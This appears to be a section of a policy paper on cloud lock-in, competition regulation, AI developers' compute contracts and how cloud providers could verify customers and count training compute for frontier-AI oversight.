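Customers pay an egress fee when they move data out of a provider's cloud. Ofcom found that AWS, Microsoft and Google charged similar fees, about five to ten times those of some smaller competitors such as Oracle and OVHcloud, and probably more than the transfers cost them. In its customer research, 78% of respondents wanted the fees reduced or removed. The CMA considered the fees a key barrier and said they most affect smaller customers and those who store a lot of data relative to what they spend.

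A company training a frontier model may also store a lot of data, but the fee for moving it out is tiny compared with what the company spends on chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 60,000 H100 chips 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $260 million. For years, AWS's list price for sending data out of its main US region has started at 9 cents a gigabyte, with lower rates for larger volumes, down to 5 cents. The table uses 9 cents for every gigabyte, which overstates the bill.

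| Data to be moved | Size | Egress fee | Share of the run's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bytes each | 60 terabytes | $5,400 | 0.002% |
| Large collection of images and video | 10 petabytes | $900,000 | 0.35% |
| Collection ten times larger | 100 petabytes | $9 million | 3.5% |

The fee would reach a tenth of the cost of the run only at about 290 petabytes, nearly 5,000 times the size of the text dataset. But a fee that is negligible for the developer can be a serious obstacle for a customer that spends much less on cloud services. A broadcaster with 10 petabytes of archived video would pay $900,000 to leave, the same as the developer in the second row. If the broadcaster pays about 2 cents per gigabyte a month for storage and rents little else, that is four and a half months of its entire cloud bill.

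Delay is a bigger financial risk for the developer than the egress fee. At $2 an hour each, 60,000 chips cost $2.9 million a day whether or not they are working, so losing one day while engineers get the run going in the new cloud would cost about three times as much as the $900,000 fee for moving the 10 petabytes. In the previous section's illustration, the developer's total switching cost was $30 million. The egress fee would be 3% of that, so other costs would have to make up the rest.

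### Engineering, commitments and licenses

Engineering is a more plausible source of lock-in. Cloud providers offer similar services with different features and interfaces, so a customer often has to rebuild its software to switch. The CMA also blamed delays in sending data between clouds, staff skills that do not transfer, and too little information from providers on how to get around these obstacles. Ofcom found unnecessary differences even in supporting services such as security, access management and billing. It thought the problem was worst for customers that run many applications or depend on many of their provider's proprietary services.

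A training run is a single, very large application that mostly needs chips, a fast network and storage. Ofcom noted that customers who buy a few basic infrastructure products may find it relatively easy to move. Containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, also make moving easier. The developer still has to adapt its software to a new network and storage system and learn how the new cluster fails. It has much more work to do if it has tuned its code to a provider's own chips, such as Google's TPUs. A developer that also serves its model to millions of users from the same cloud faces the usual switching problems of a large business customer, though it could leave that work where it is and move only the training.

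The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 2026) predicted that AI coding agents would at least somewhat reduce the engineering effort of switching clouds or using several. The firms that build these agents are presumably best placed to benefit.

The British authorities disagreed about committed-spend discounts, which give customers a lower price for promising to spend a set amount with one provider. Ofcom worried that these discounts, which grow with the amount spent, encourage large customers to give nearly all their work to one provider. The CMA agreed that the discounts can affect where customers place their work, but concluded that other providers can profitably compete against them and that the discounts in their current form do not harm competition.

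For oversight, a developer's commitment to spend matters more than the discount it gets in return. Another provider may match the discount, but a developer that leaves before the commitment ends may still owe the unspent amount. Of the obstacles the two inquiries examined, this one probably applies most directly to large training runs.

The CMA also looked at cloud credits, which let a customer use a certain amount of computing for free. It found no current harm, but recognized that small providers may be unable to match the credits that AWS, Microsoft and Google offer. Credits could help an AI regulator because they give new developers, who don't yet face switching costs, a reason to start with a large provider that is likely to be supervised.

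The remaining obstacle is Microsoft's software licensing. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for products such as Windows Server and SQL Server than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. It also found that customers usually cannot use their existing licenses for certain products on AWS or Google. These terms matter a great deal to a company that runs its accounts on Microsoft databases, but they have almost no bearing on AI training because training clusters generally run Linux and open-source software.

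### Ordinary customers and AI developers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary businesses, which is its main weakness. The CMA said that only a small number of customers, mainly AI model developers, rent the specialized chips used for AI. It took this as evidence that the supply of these chips was not yet having much effect on the rest of the cloud market, and it judged that computing on these chips and other cloud computing cannot substitute for each other.

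The switching rate is therefore weak evidence of how often AI developers change provider. Suppose a country has 10,000 cloud customers and ten of them train large models. If all ten changed provider every year and nobody else did, the annual switching rate would be 0.1%, which is consistent with the CMA's figure of less than 1%. The figure also gives every customer equal weight, regardless of spending or chip use, so the departure of a developer spending $500 million a year affects it as much as the departure of a small online shop.

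The market shares are similarly limited because they cover all cloud spending. A neocloud with a tiny share of that spending could have a much larger share of the AI chips for rent. The CMA did judge that Microsoft, AWS and Google are all strong suppliers of AI computing and that other cloud providers are significantly weaker. This gives some support to the concentration hypothesis, but it doesn't show how difficult or expensive it is for a developer to move from one of the three to another, or to a specialist provider.

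It is hard to say whether AI developers are more or less locked in than ordinary cloud customers. They have skilled engineers and fairly portable software, which should make them less locked in than a typical business. But they need far more chips than most providers have free, and their contracts with providers can be very large. Answering the question requires evidence about the developers themselves.

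### What regulators are changing

The inquiries have led to measures that should make it easier for all customers to leave a cloud provider. In July 2025, the CMA's inquiry group recommended that its board prioritize investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. A firm with this status is subject to conduct rules that the CMA designs for it. In March 2026, the board decided to accept voluntary changes from the two companies instead, but kept the option of a formal investigation.

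According to the CMA, Microsoft and AWS now waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a UK customer switches provider, even if it moves only one service. The previous limit was 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. Both companies also charge less for transfers by customers who use several clouds at once, and have agreed to connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's. Some of Microsoft's terms apply only to its UK data centers, so a British developer training a model in Texas would benefit less from them.

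In October 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two companies had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centers to competitors', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between providers, and planned another review for spring 2027. A full investigation of the cloud sector remains possible, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). In November, the CMA called for evidence on access management and on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). Some AI developers run their training clusters on Kubernetes, so this work could affect them more than the end of switching fees does.

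A separate case covers Microsoft's business software, including the licensing that the cloud inquiry criticized. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and a final decision is due by February 13, 2027.

The European Union has gone further with its Data Act. For customers who use several clouds, the Act caps fees for transfers between them at the provider's cost, and from January 2027 it abolishes all switching charges. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation* adds that the Act forbids providers to maintain technical, contractual or organizational obstacles to switching. However, the Act does not count early termination penalties as switching charges. Mondaq's *Ofcom's cloud market study* (2023) noted that the draft Act had no direct equivalent to Ofcom's concern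 about committed-spend discounts. The Act thus removes charges that are trivial for a large training run but mostly leaves in place the cost of breaking a spending commitment, which may matter most.

On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the first cloud services to be designated. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the reasons. The two are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Businesses depend strongly on them because of their size and the breadth of their services, and proprietary technical features in particular make switching difficult. The Commission thinks heavy investment in AI services reinforces this dependence.

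The companies have six months, until June 2027, to comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*, expected the duties to include making their services work with competitors' services and limiting customer lock-in, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. The Commission is still considering whether the cloud market needs additional rules, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks*.

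In the Digital Markets Act, a "gatekeeper" is a company that other businesses depend on to reach their customers, which is different from Kraakman's meaning. The designation gives the company duties toward those businesses. It does not require AWS or Azure to report on any customer or turn one away.

### Does easier switching weaken oversight?

Competition policy could in principle weaken AI oversight, since lower switching costs also make it cheaper to move to an unsupervised provider. So far the effect is probably slight for large training runs. If the new rules removed the whole $900,000 egress fee from a switching cost of $30 million, a developer planning over three years would need to gain $9.7 million a year from leaving, rather than $10 million, to cover the cost. Common technical standards could reduce the cost by much more, and so could better coding agents, whatever the authorities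 do.

Leaving the barriers in place to keep AI developers where a government can see them would be an expensive way to supervise a few companies. The CMA calculated, as an illustration, that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if cloud prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market. Hospitals, shops and banks would bear part of that cost, and the developers who most wanted to avoid oversight might leave anyway. The CMA would not make this trade-off on its own initiative, because it regards broad questions of technology, industrial and security policy as matters for the government.

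A better answer to the conflict is to put the same duties on every provider, so that switching does not help a developer avoid oversight. Easy switching might then even be useful, because customers of a suspended provider could move quickly to a compliant one, which would make the authority less reluctant to punish a large provider.

How well this works depends on where customers go when switching becomes easier. The British measures begin with connections among AWS, Microsoft and Google, which any serious scheme would cover. But the CMA also hopes that lower barriers will create opportunities for new cloud companies from around the world, and a British or American reporting rule may not reach some of them. The Data Act also helps customers move to their own hardware, and a large AI developer that did so would end up reporting on itself.

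Oversight could also harm competition. Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have a limited effect, which is probably right for cloud customers, but the risk is more serious among providers. The fixed cost of compliance falls hardest on small providers, which the CMA found already have higher average costs. A badly designed rule could therefore drive some of them out and entrench the companies that the competition authorities are trying to restrain. Applying the duty only to providers that host very large training runs would spare most small providers. A small provider that had just won its first frontier customer would still need help with the fixed cost, perhaps through a shared service for checking identities.

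Even if all cloud providers have the same reporting duties, a developer can avoid being reported by splitting a training run among them, which is called compute structuring. Suppose that three providers must each report any customer that uses more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer that runs successive stages of a training run on the three clouds, at 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP each, uses 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but no provider has to report it. The developer must move the model between stages, but moving even a 20-terabyte checkpoint would cost only $1,800 at 9 cents a gigabyte, and less with at-cost transfer pricing or direct links between data centers. Adding up each customer's use across providers would reveal this only if the providers also reported use below the threshold.

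## How AI developers obtain their computing power

The competition authorities learned little about the few companies that train the largest AI models. Better evidence comes from those companies' own documents, above all the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before a planned public share sale. A company planning such a sale has to tell investors whom it has promised to pay and on what terms. Anthropic's commitments are enormous and tie it to its providers far more firmly than egress fees could. But they mostly oblige it to spend money, and leave it considerable freedom to choose where it runs any particular training job.

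### Who supplies the leading developers

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and trains its Gemini models on them in its own data centers. Meta also trains mostly on its own hardware. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins cite Meta's Llama models as landmark cases of training on a private cluster in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a study of where AI chips are located. But Meta also rents computing power. In September 2025, it agreed to pay the AI cloud company CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion through 2031.

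xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX and trains in SpaceX's own data centers. SpaceX told investors that it has enough capacity for its own models and for paying customers, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. The best-known of those customers is Anthropic, which competes with xAI.

China has both kinds of developer. Alibaba trains its Qwen models and runs one of the country's largest public clouds. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token of text, puts that run at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below every compute threshold now in law.

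OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use, so a rule aimed at cloud companies would tell a government most about these two.

| Developer | Rented or owned | Main suppliers | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly rented | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave | $250bn commitment to Microsoft (October 2025); $38bn to Amazon over seven years (November 2025), later enlarged |
| Anthropic | Rented, with leased hardware at its own sites to come | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda, Broadcom | Minimum of $276.2bn to the three large clouds; up to $120.5bn to SpaceX |
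| Google | Owned | Itself | None needed |
| Meta | Mostly owned | Itself, CoreWeave | Up to $14.2bn to CoreWeave through 2031 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Owned | Itself, with Nvidia chips | Rents spare capacity to Anthropic |
| Alibaba | Owned | Itself | None needed |

### What ties a developer to its provider

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff learned. The staff called switching costs an area to watch, but did not try to measure them or judge their effect on competition. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) records that two commissioners supported only part of the report. The report is still the best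 account available outside these firms of how the deals work, although it redacts the companies' secrets and its evidence from them stops in September 2024.

The most obvious tie between an AI developer and a cloud provider is a commitment to spend a minimum amount. At the time of the staff report, Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion to Google's. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by November 2026 those minimums had grown to $110.0 billion and $121.3 billion, with another $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The Google contract runs to July 2033 and the Amazon contract to April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with either company, it pays the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Microsoft's terms are a little looser,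 because Anthropic can drop any block of capacity not yet delivered.

Providers also invest in their customers. By the end of 2024, Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Microsoft had put about $13.75 billion into OpenAI. The FTC staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of this money on the investor's cloud. One provider noted internally that it was risking little, since it could resell the hardware or use it itself if the developer ran out of money. Amazon's total has since reached $18 billion, and Google holds an option to buy another $10 billion of Anthropic shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). A developer that fell out with Amazon could therefore lose funding as well as access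 to chips.

Scarcity of chips and power also keeps developers with their current providers, though it is not a switching cost. In late 2023 developers waited months to rent AI chips from the major clouds, and one told reporters that access was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. Power is now scarce as well, and companies often describe their deals in gigawatts. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon cover up to five gigawatts, and those with Google and Broadcom cover another five (Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, network and cooling, five gigawatts would run roughly 3.6 million H100s, and a developer could not replace that much capacity in a month. In the earlier inequality, scarcity raises p, the yearly disadvantage of the alternative, and it would keep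 a developer with its provider even without a contract.

Software also makes it harder to switch chips. Programs written for Nvidia's chips use its CUDA platform, which works on no other company's chips, and Amazon's Trainium chips need a different set of tools. The FTC staff worried that a developer relying on a cloud company's own chips would have to change both cloud and chip to leave, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not sell theirs. Providers understood this, and at least one saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major developer didn't train only on a competitor's chips.

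A large enough developer with software written for Google's TPU chips can now run it outside Google's cloud. Anthropic has signed about $161 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through the chip company Broadcom, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Such a developer is still tied to the chip, which matters to Google's competitors, but an agency can no longer rely on Google's cloud business to report it as a customer.

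### OpenAI's exit from exclusivity

OpenAI was once tied to a single cloud provider. Microsoft became its exclusive provider in July 2019, and the two companies renewed the arrangement in 2023. Moving to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, apparently took time. The FTC staff found a change to OpenAI's public code, labeled "move to azure" and dated December 2020, and concluded that the migration was still going on 17 months after the deal. That figure is unreliable, because the code belonged to GPT-2, an old model by then, and Microsoft had already announced a supercomputer built for OpenAI in May 2020. Ten months is a better guess at how long the important work had to wait, and much of that time was spent building the supercomputer.

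OpenAI's exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft ended in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. In October 2025 it gave up that right, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within a week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. It had already signed contracts with CoreWeave and Oracle, the latter reportedly for $300 billion. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI enlarged its Amazon contract by $100 billion over eight years.

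The tightest contract in the industry did not keep OpenAI from adding suppliers once it needed more chips than Microsoft would provide. The contract did slow OpenAI down, and OpenAI had to make a larger commitment to Microsoft in exchange for the freedom to use other suppliers. From July to September 2026, OpenAI still paid Microsoft $10 billion, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That total does not separate training from answering users, which a company can leave with its old provider for years after moving its training.

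This kind of lock-in is awkward for an agency. OpenAI remains a very large Microsoft customer, so Microsoft would always have something to report, but it might not see the training run the agency most needed to know about.

### Anthropic's several clouds

Anthropic planned for this earlier. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. It also uses AMD's chips, and has built software that assigns each job to a suitable chip in one of several clouds. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that this took years of heavy investment, partly to reduce Anthropic's dependence on any single supplier. This is consistent with Farrell and Klemperer's work, in which a buyer that expects trouble later pays early for a second source.

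A developer can sign a very large computing contract and still be free to leave it early. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). Anthropic would pay about $3.75 billion during the notice period, a twelfth of what it expected to pay over the whole term. It would still have to find as many chips elsewhere.

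Even so, Anthropic can get more capacity quickly when it is willing to pay. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Its total spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter was $9.9 billion. If the two figures cover the same kinds of cost, about half of that spending went to deals it could let lapse fairly soon.

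At $2 per chip-hour, a reportable run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s working at 34% of their peak speed would cost about $165 million, or 3.3% of what Anthropic spent on short-term compute in those three months. (With the higher chip count that Heim and colleagues give, it would cost $260 million, or about 5%.) Spread evenly over their terms, Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $34 billion a year, and the run would cost less than 1% of that. A developer in this position could place such a run almost anywhere and still meet every minimum by using the large clouds for other work. Its contracts would therefore do almost nothing to stop it from training one model elsewhere, even though they would make it very expensive to stop being Amazon's customer.

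A smaller developer has less room to use other providers. If it has committed nearly its whole budget to one cloud, a single large run elsewhere means paying for the new chips as well as the ones it leaves idle. Spending commitments are probably most effective at keeping mid-sized developers with one provider, and rather ineffective at keeping the largest ones, which regulators most want to watch.

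### When the provider needs the customer

Cloud providers also depend on AI developers. OpenAI's $10 billion was about 11% of Microsoft's $92.3 billion in revenue for the quarter. In January 2026, Microsoft said OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future revenue. OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle would be more than half of the $523 billion that Oracle had under contract in November 2025. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion backlog of Amazon's cloud business at the end of September 2026, by Sean's calculation. SpaceX's AI business drove its first profit as a public company, in 2026 (Parekh).

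How this affects a provider's willingness to report depends largely on the contract. Amazon is fairly safe because Anthropic owes it the minimum regardless, and a legally required report is unlikely to count as a serious breach. Here lock-in helps oversight as Gilson described for lawyers, because the customer can't easily punish the provider for doing its duty.

A provider in SpaceX's position has more to lose by reporting. Such a provider might earn $3 billion a year from a customer who can leave with 90 days' notice. If reporting adds five percentage points to the chance of losing that customer, the expected loss over three years is $450 million. If the authority would discover a missing report one time in five, the fine would have to exceed $2.25 billion to make reporting cheaper than not reporting. The customer may have nowhere else to go, in which case five points is too high, but a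 provider with one dominant customer is unlikely to risk reporting on that assumption.

Heim and colleagues also want providers to limit or cut off access when a developer breaks the rules, which is harder than reporting. Suspending Anthropic for one month would cost SpaceX $1.25 billion at the May price. Withholding capacity might also give the customer grounds to cancel. The law would need to establish that obeying an official order is not a breach of contract. Otherwise, Anthropic could use the clause that now keeps it with Amazon to leave.

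A cloud provider that owns part of a developer loses money when a report lowers the developer's value. The provider may also sell the developer's models. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

Cloud providers and the AI developers they partner with learn an unusual amount about each other. FTC staff found that some providers received weekly revenue trends and customer counts, and that in at least one partnership, engineers worked inside the other company. One provider described its developer partner as a crystal ball for future infrastructure needs. Such a provider could tell an agency much more than one that only rents out chips and measures their use.

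Developers have commercial reasons to dislike closer scrutiny by their cloud providers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all build their own AI models, and Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could learn things that inform their own strategies. A rule that required providers to look more closely at a customer's work would add to the developer's fear of its competitors, and so to v, the burden it would avoid by leaving. Sending the authority only the usage figures a provider already collects for billing would add much less.

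### Developers that supply themselves

A know-your-customer rule does not help an agency oversee Google, Meta or xAI when they train on their own machines, because the customer and the provider are the same company. The agency would learn nothing from even a fully accurate report by Google's cloud division on Google's AI laboratory. Greater lock-in or concentration among cloud companies would not change this.

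A duty on owners to declare their clusters, like the one in the 2023 US order, would add more useful information, because an agency could work out how much computing each site can do. A cluster of 200,000 H100s, running at 34% of its peak, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days, so it could complete about 21 training runs of that size in a year. If the owner reported two, the agency would know that most of the capacity had gone to something else, but not to what, because the declaration only sets an upper limit on the number of runs. The agency could ask, and the owner might truthfully answer that the cluster was serving users.

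Owners can lie about the size of their clusters, but an agency could check their declarations against chip makers' deliveries. Very few companies sell these chips in quantity. If they reported how many they delivered to a country, the agency could subtract the number that owners declared there. If 500,000 chips were delivered and 440,000 declared, 60,000 would be unaccounted for, which is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Some would be spares, failed chips or resales, and the agency would have to tell these apart from a hidden cluster. This check depends on the concentration of chip makers and is unaffected by the developer's switching costs.

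The site also needs electricity. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 60,000 H100s draw about 84 megawatts, as much as 70,000 American homes use on average. The local utility has to know about this demand, and so does whoever approves a new substation or a set of gas turbines. Satellite images show the buildings, cooling equipment and generators. The research group Epoch AI uses such images, permits and company announcements to keep a public database of the largest AI data centers. Governments can also count turbines from the air, as an environmental group did in 2025 when it photographed 35 at xAI's site in Memphis, where the company had applied for a permit for 15.

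Photographs reveal much less about what happens inside a data center. xAI built the Colossus data centers in Memphis for its own models, and Anthropic now rents capacity there, but the buildings would look the same from above whichever company was training. Small clusters barely show up. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about three megawatts, which an ordinary data center can supply without drawing attention. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025 and estimated that it covered only 10% to 20% of the world's computing power in such machines.

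Anthropic is moving toward its own hardware through a program called Anthropic Direct. According to Forlini, outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the compute. The investor site Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan, reported in June 2026, for a separate company to borrow about $36 billion to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

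In such an arrangement, the landlord supplies a building, the lender owns the chips, and Anthropic decides what runs on them, so it is not obvious which of them is the compute provider. A rule written for cloud companies might not apply to any of them. But several outsiders know exactly how many chips there are and where they are, because they have lent money against them. If chip lessors and data center operators had to confirm the size of a site, an agency would have an independent record that it would not get from a developer that paid for everything with its own cash. Few developers can pay for a site of this scale that way, though Google and Meta come closest.

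### Neoclouds, foreign providers and geography

Neoclouds are a real alternative for a developer that is unhappy with its hyperscaler, although nobody outside the industry can say precisely how much of the world's AI compute they hold. Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea. Its draft prospectus listed up to $86 billion for two neoclouds, the British company Nscale and the American company Lambda, which is about 11% of a possible total of $750 billion. Adding the SpaceX deals, worth up to $120.5 billion, raises the share of specialist suppliers to roughly a quarter, though the figures come from different versions of the filing.

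Developers rent some neocloud capacity through hyperscalers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and in October 2026 it told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving late. When a developer rents neocloud capacity through Microsoft, information about the customer and the machines is split between Microsoft and the neocloud, respectively. An agency that supervised only one of the two companies would lack the other's information, and an agency that received reports from both might count the same run twice.

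Neoclouds are harder to supervise than large cloud companies in some ways and easier in others. There are more of them, and compliance costs weigh more heavily on each. But they depend on Nvidia for chips, so much that Nvidia reportedly demands their customer lists, and this dependence makes them easier to find. A neocloud with three large tenants also has less checking to do than a cloud company with a million accounts. The greater difficulty is that it may not survive losing one of those tenants, so it has the strongest reason to accommodate them. The list of firms to supervise can also change quickly. SpaceX became one of Anthropic's largest suppliers within months, and an agency with a fixed list of cloud companies drawn up in 2025 would have missed it.

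Foreign providers raise the problem of jurisdiction. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the public cloud regions (groups of connected data centers) of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these, in 30 countries, offered Nvidia AI chips. China had 27 of the regions with Nvidia chips and the United States had 22, which together is almost as many as all other countries combined.

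In 2023, the large clouds offered the newest chip, the H100, in only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Its predecessor, the A100, was available in 48 regions, including 18 in the United States and nine in China. A developer that wanted to rent the best chips from a large cloud outside the United States therefore had almost no options, whatever its switching costs.

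The census leaves out TPUs, neoclouds and private clusters, and it counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands. Providers treat their chip counts as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would or could supply them. One expert thought smuggled chips in China were probably going into private clusters, where they would attract less attention than in a public cloud.

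The census is also three years old. It found no AI chips for rent in the United Arab Emirates, but in May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Chinese developers have also used data centers outside China. As good chips spread to more countries, p falls for a developer that wants to leave, and its switching costs matter more. Location also doesn't settle which law applies. An American hyperscaler's region in the Netherlands is on Dutch soil, but the US government can still impose legal obligations on the company. It has much less power over a non-American provider there, except through the chips that provider needs to buy.

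### What the contracts leave out

Anthropic's filing is more informative than anything the other developers have published, but the company's total commitments are still hard to determine from it. On October 26, 2026, Forlini put its compute and infrastructure commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. The same day, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put them at up to $750 billion, including chip leases. The commitments in the amended filing a week later came to $895.4 billion. The totals differ partly because of new deals and partly because they include different things.

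Dollar amounts are also a poor measure of computing power. Microsoft's $44.9 billion covers about six years and eight months. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 384,000 chips running continuously, or half as many at $4. The actual price is secret, and a newer chip does several times the work of an H100. No one can tell from a minimum payment how much of the capacity will go to training and how much to answering users, which an agency would want to know first.

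Google, Alibaba and xAI have no supply contracts for their own work. Where such contracts exist, companies rarely publish the clauses on confidentiality or on how a provider will respond when a government asks about a customer. A provider might have promised to warn the developer first, or to contest any request it considers too broad. A reporting law would have to override such promises explicitly, because a provider that depends on one customer for 45% of its future revenue has a strong reason to keep them.

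## What a cloud provider can detect, count and report

Lock-in helps a regulator only if the provider can learn something worth reporting about the customers it keeps. Providers can check who is behind an account and count the chip-hours it uses, using records they mostly have already. Determining what the chips were doing is harder, and some of what a regulator would most like to know can be learned only by reading the customer's code or data.

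### Who is behind the account

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives the most detailed proposal for identity checks on compute customers, adapted from banking. The provider would collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also identify the company's beneficial owners. Under the US Treasury definition the paper cites, these are the people who hold at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it. The provider would check all this against government registers, ask what the compute is for, and find out whether the customer will sublet it. It would report customers that match a high-risk profile, such as those on an export blacklist or those whose source of money is unknown.

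The hard part for a provider is establishing who owns a customer. Suppose five holding companies in different countries each own 20% of a start-up. None of them reaches 25%, but if one person owns all five, that person owns the whole start-up, and the provider has to trace the ownership of each company to find out. Egan and Heim expected a new US ownership register to help from January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Heim and colleagues add that customers can fake much of what providers routinely collect, including billing and IP addresses, and that AI is making documents easier to forge.

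Checking these customers is manageable because there are few of them. An order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team, which already wants to know whether the customer can pay. A provider with a few dozen such customers can afford what banks call enhanced due diligence, which may include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners.

The identity check adds almost nothing for the leading developers, because their cloud providers already know who they are, as Amazon does with Anthropic. It is most useful for an unfamiliar company with a lot of money, but such a company is probably a new customer, so it could move to another provider without switching costs.

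### Counting the compute

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has used. The simplest method is to apply the earlier formula for a training run to everything the customer rents. Billing records show the number and type of chips and the hours rented, which customers can hardly falsify. The records don't show utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

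Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 120 days, and each can perform at most 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's B200. Together the chips can perform at most 2.25 × 10^19 operations per second. Over 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds, the customer can have used at most 2.33 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Utilization | Compute used | Above 10^26 FLOP? |
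|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 9.3 × 10^25 | No |
| 43% | 1.00 × 10^26 | Just |
| 50% | 1.17 × 10^26 | Yes |

Large training runs often achieve between 30% and 50% of the chips' peak speed, so the same bill could come from a run well below the threshold or one clearly above it. The number format, which the bill doesn't show, matters even more. These chips can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and 30% of that higher peak would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

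A provider can narrow the range by measuring. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute. A provider can also measure memory traffic, traffic between machines, and power, although power does not rise in proportion to the work done. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often already collect such data to run their services better. A provider sees less if it rents out "bare metal", meaning machines on which the customer controls all the software, but it still controls the network.

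An authority could also avoid the argument over utilization by setting the threshold in chip-hours, weighted by each chip's peak speed. The customer in the example used 28.8 million chip-hours, a figure the customer and provider must already agree on to settle the invoice. Such a rule would treat efficient and wasteful runs alike, but that seems an acceptable drawback if neither side can dispute the number.

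Even a perfect count of the compute an account uses gives only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the training run, because developers refine the model repeatedly. If the account shows 1.17 × 10^26 FLOP, the training run may have used only 2.9 to 5.8 × 10^25.

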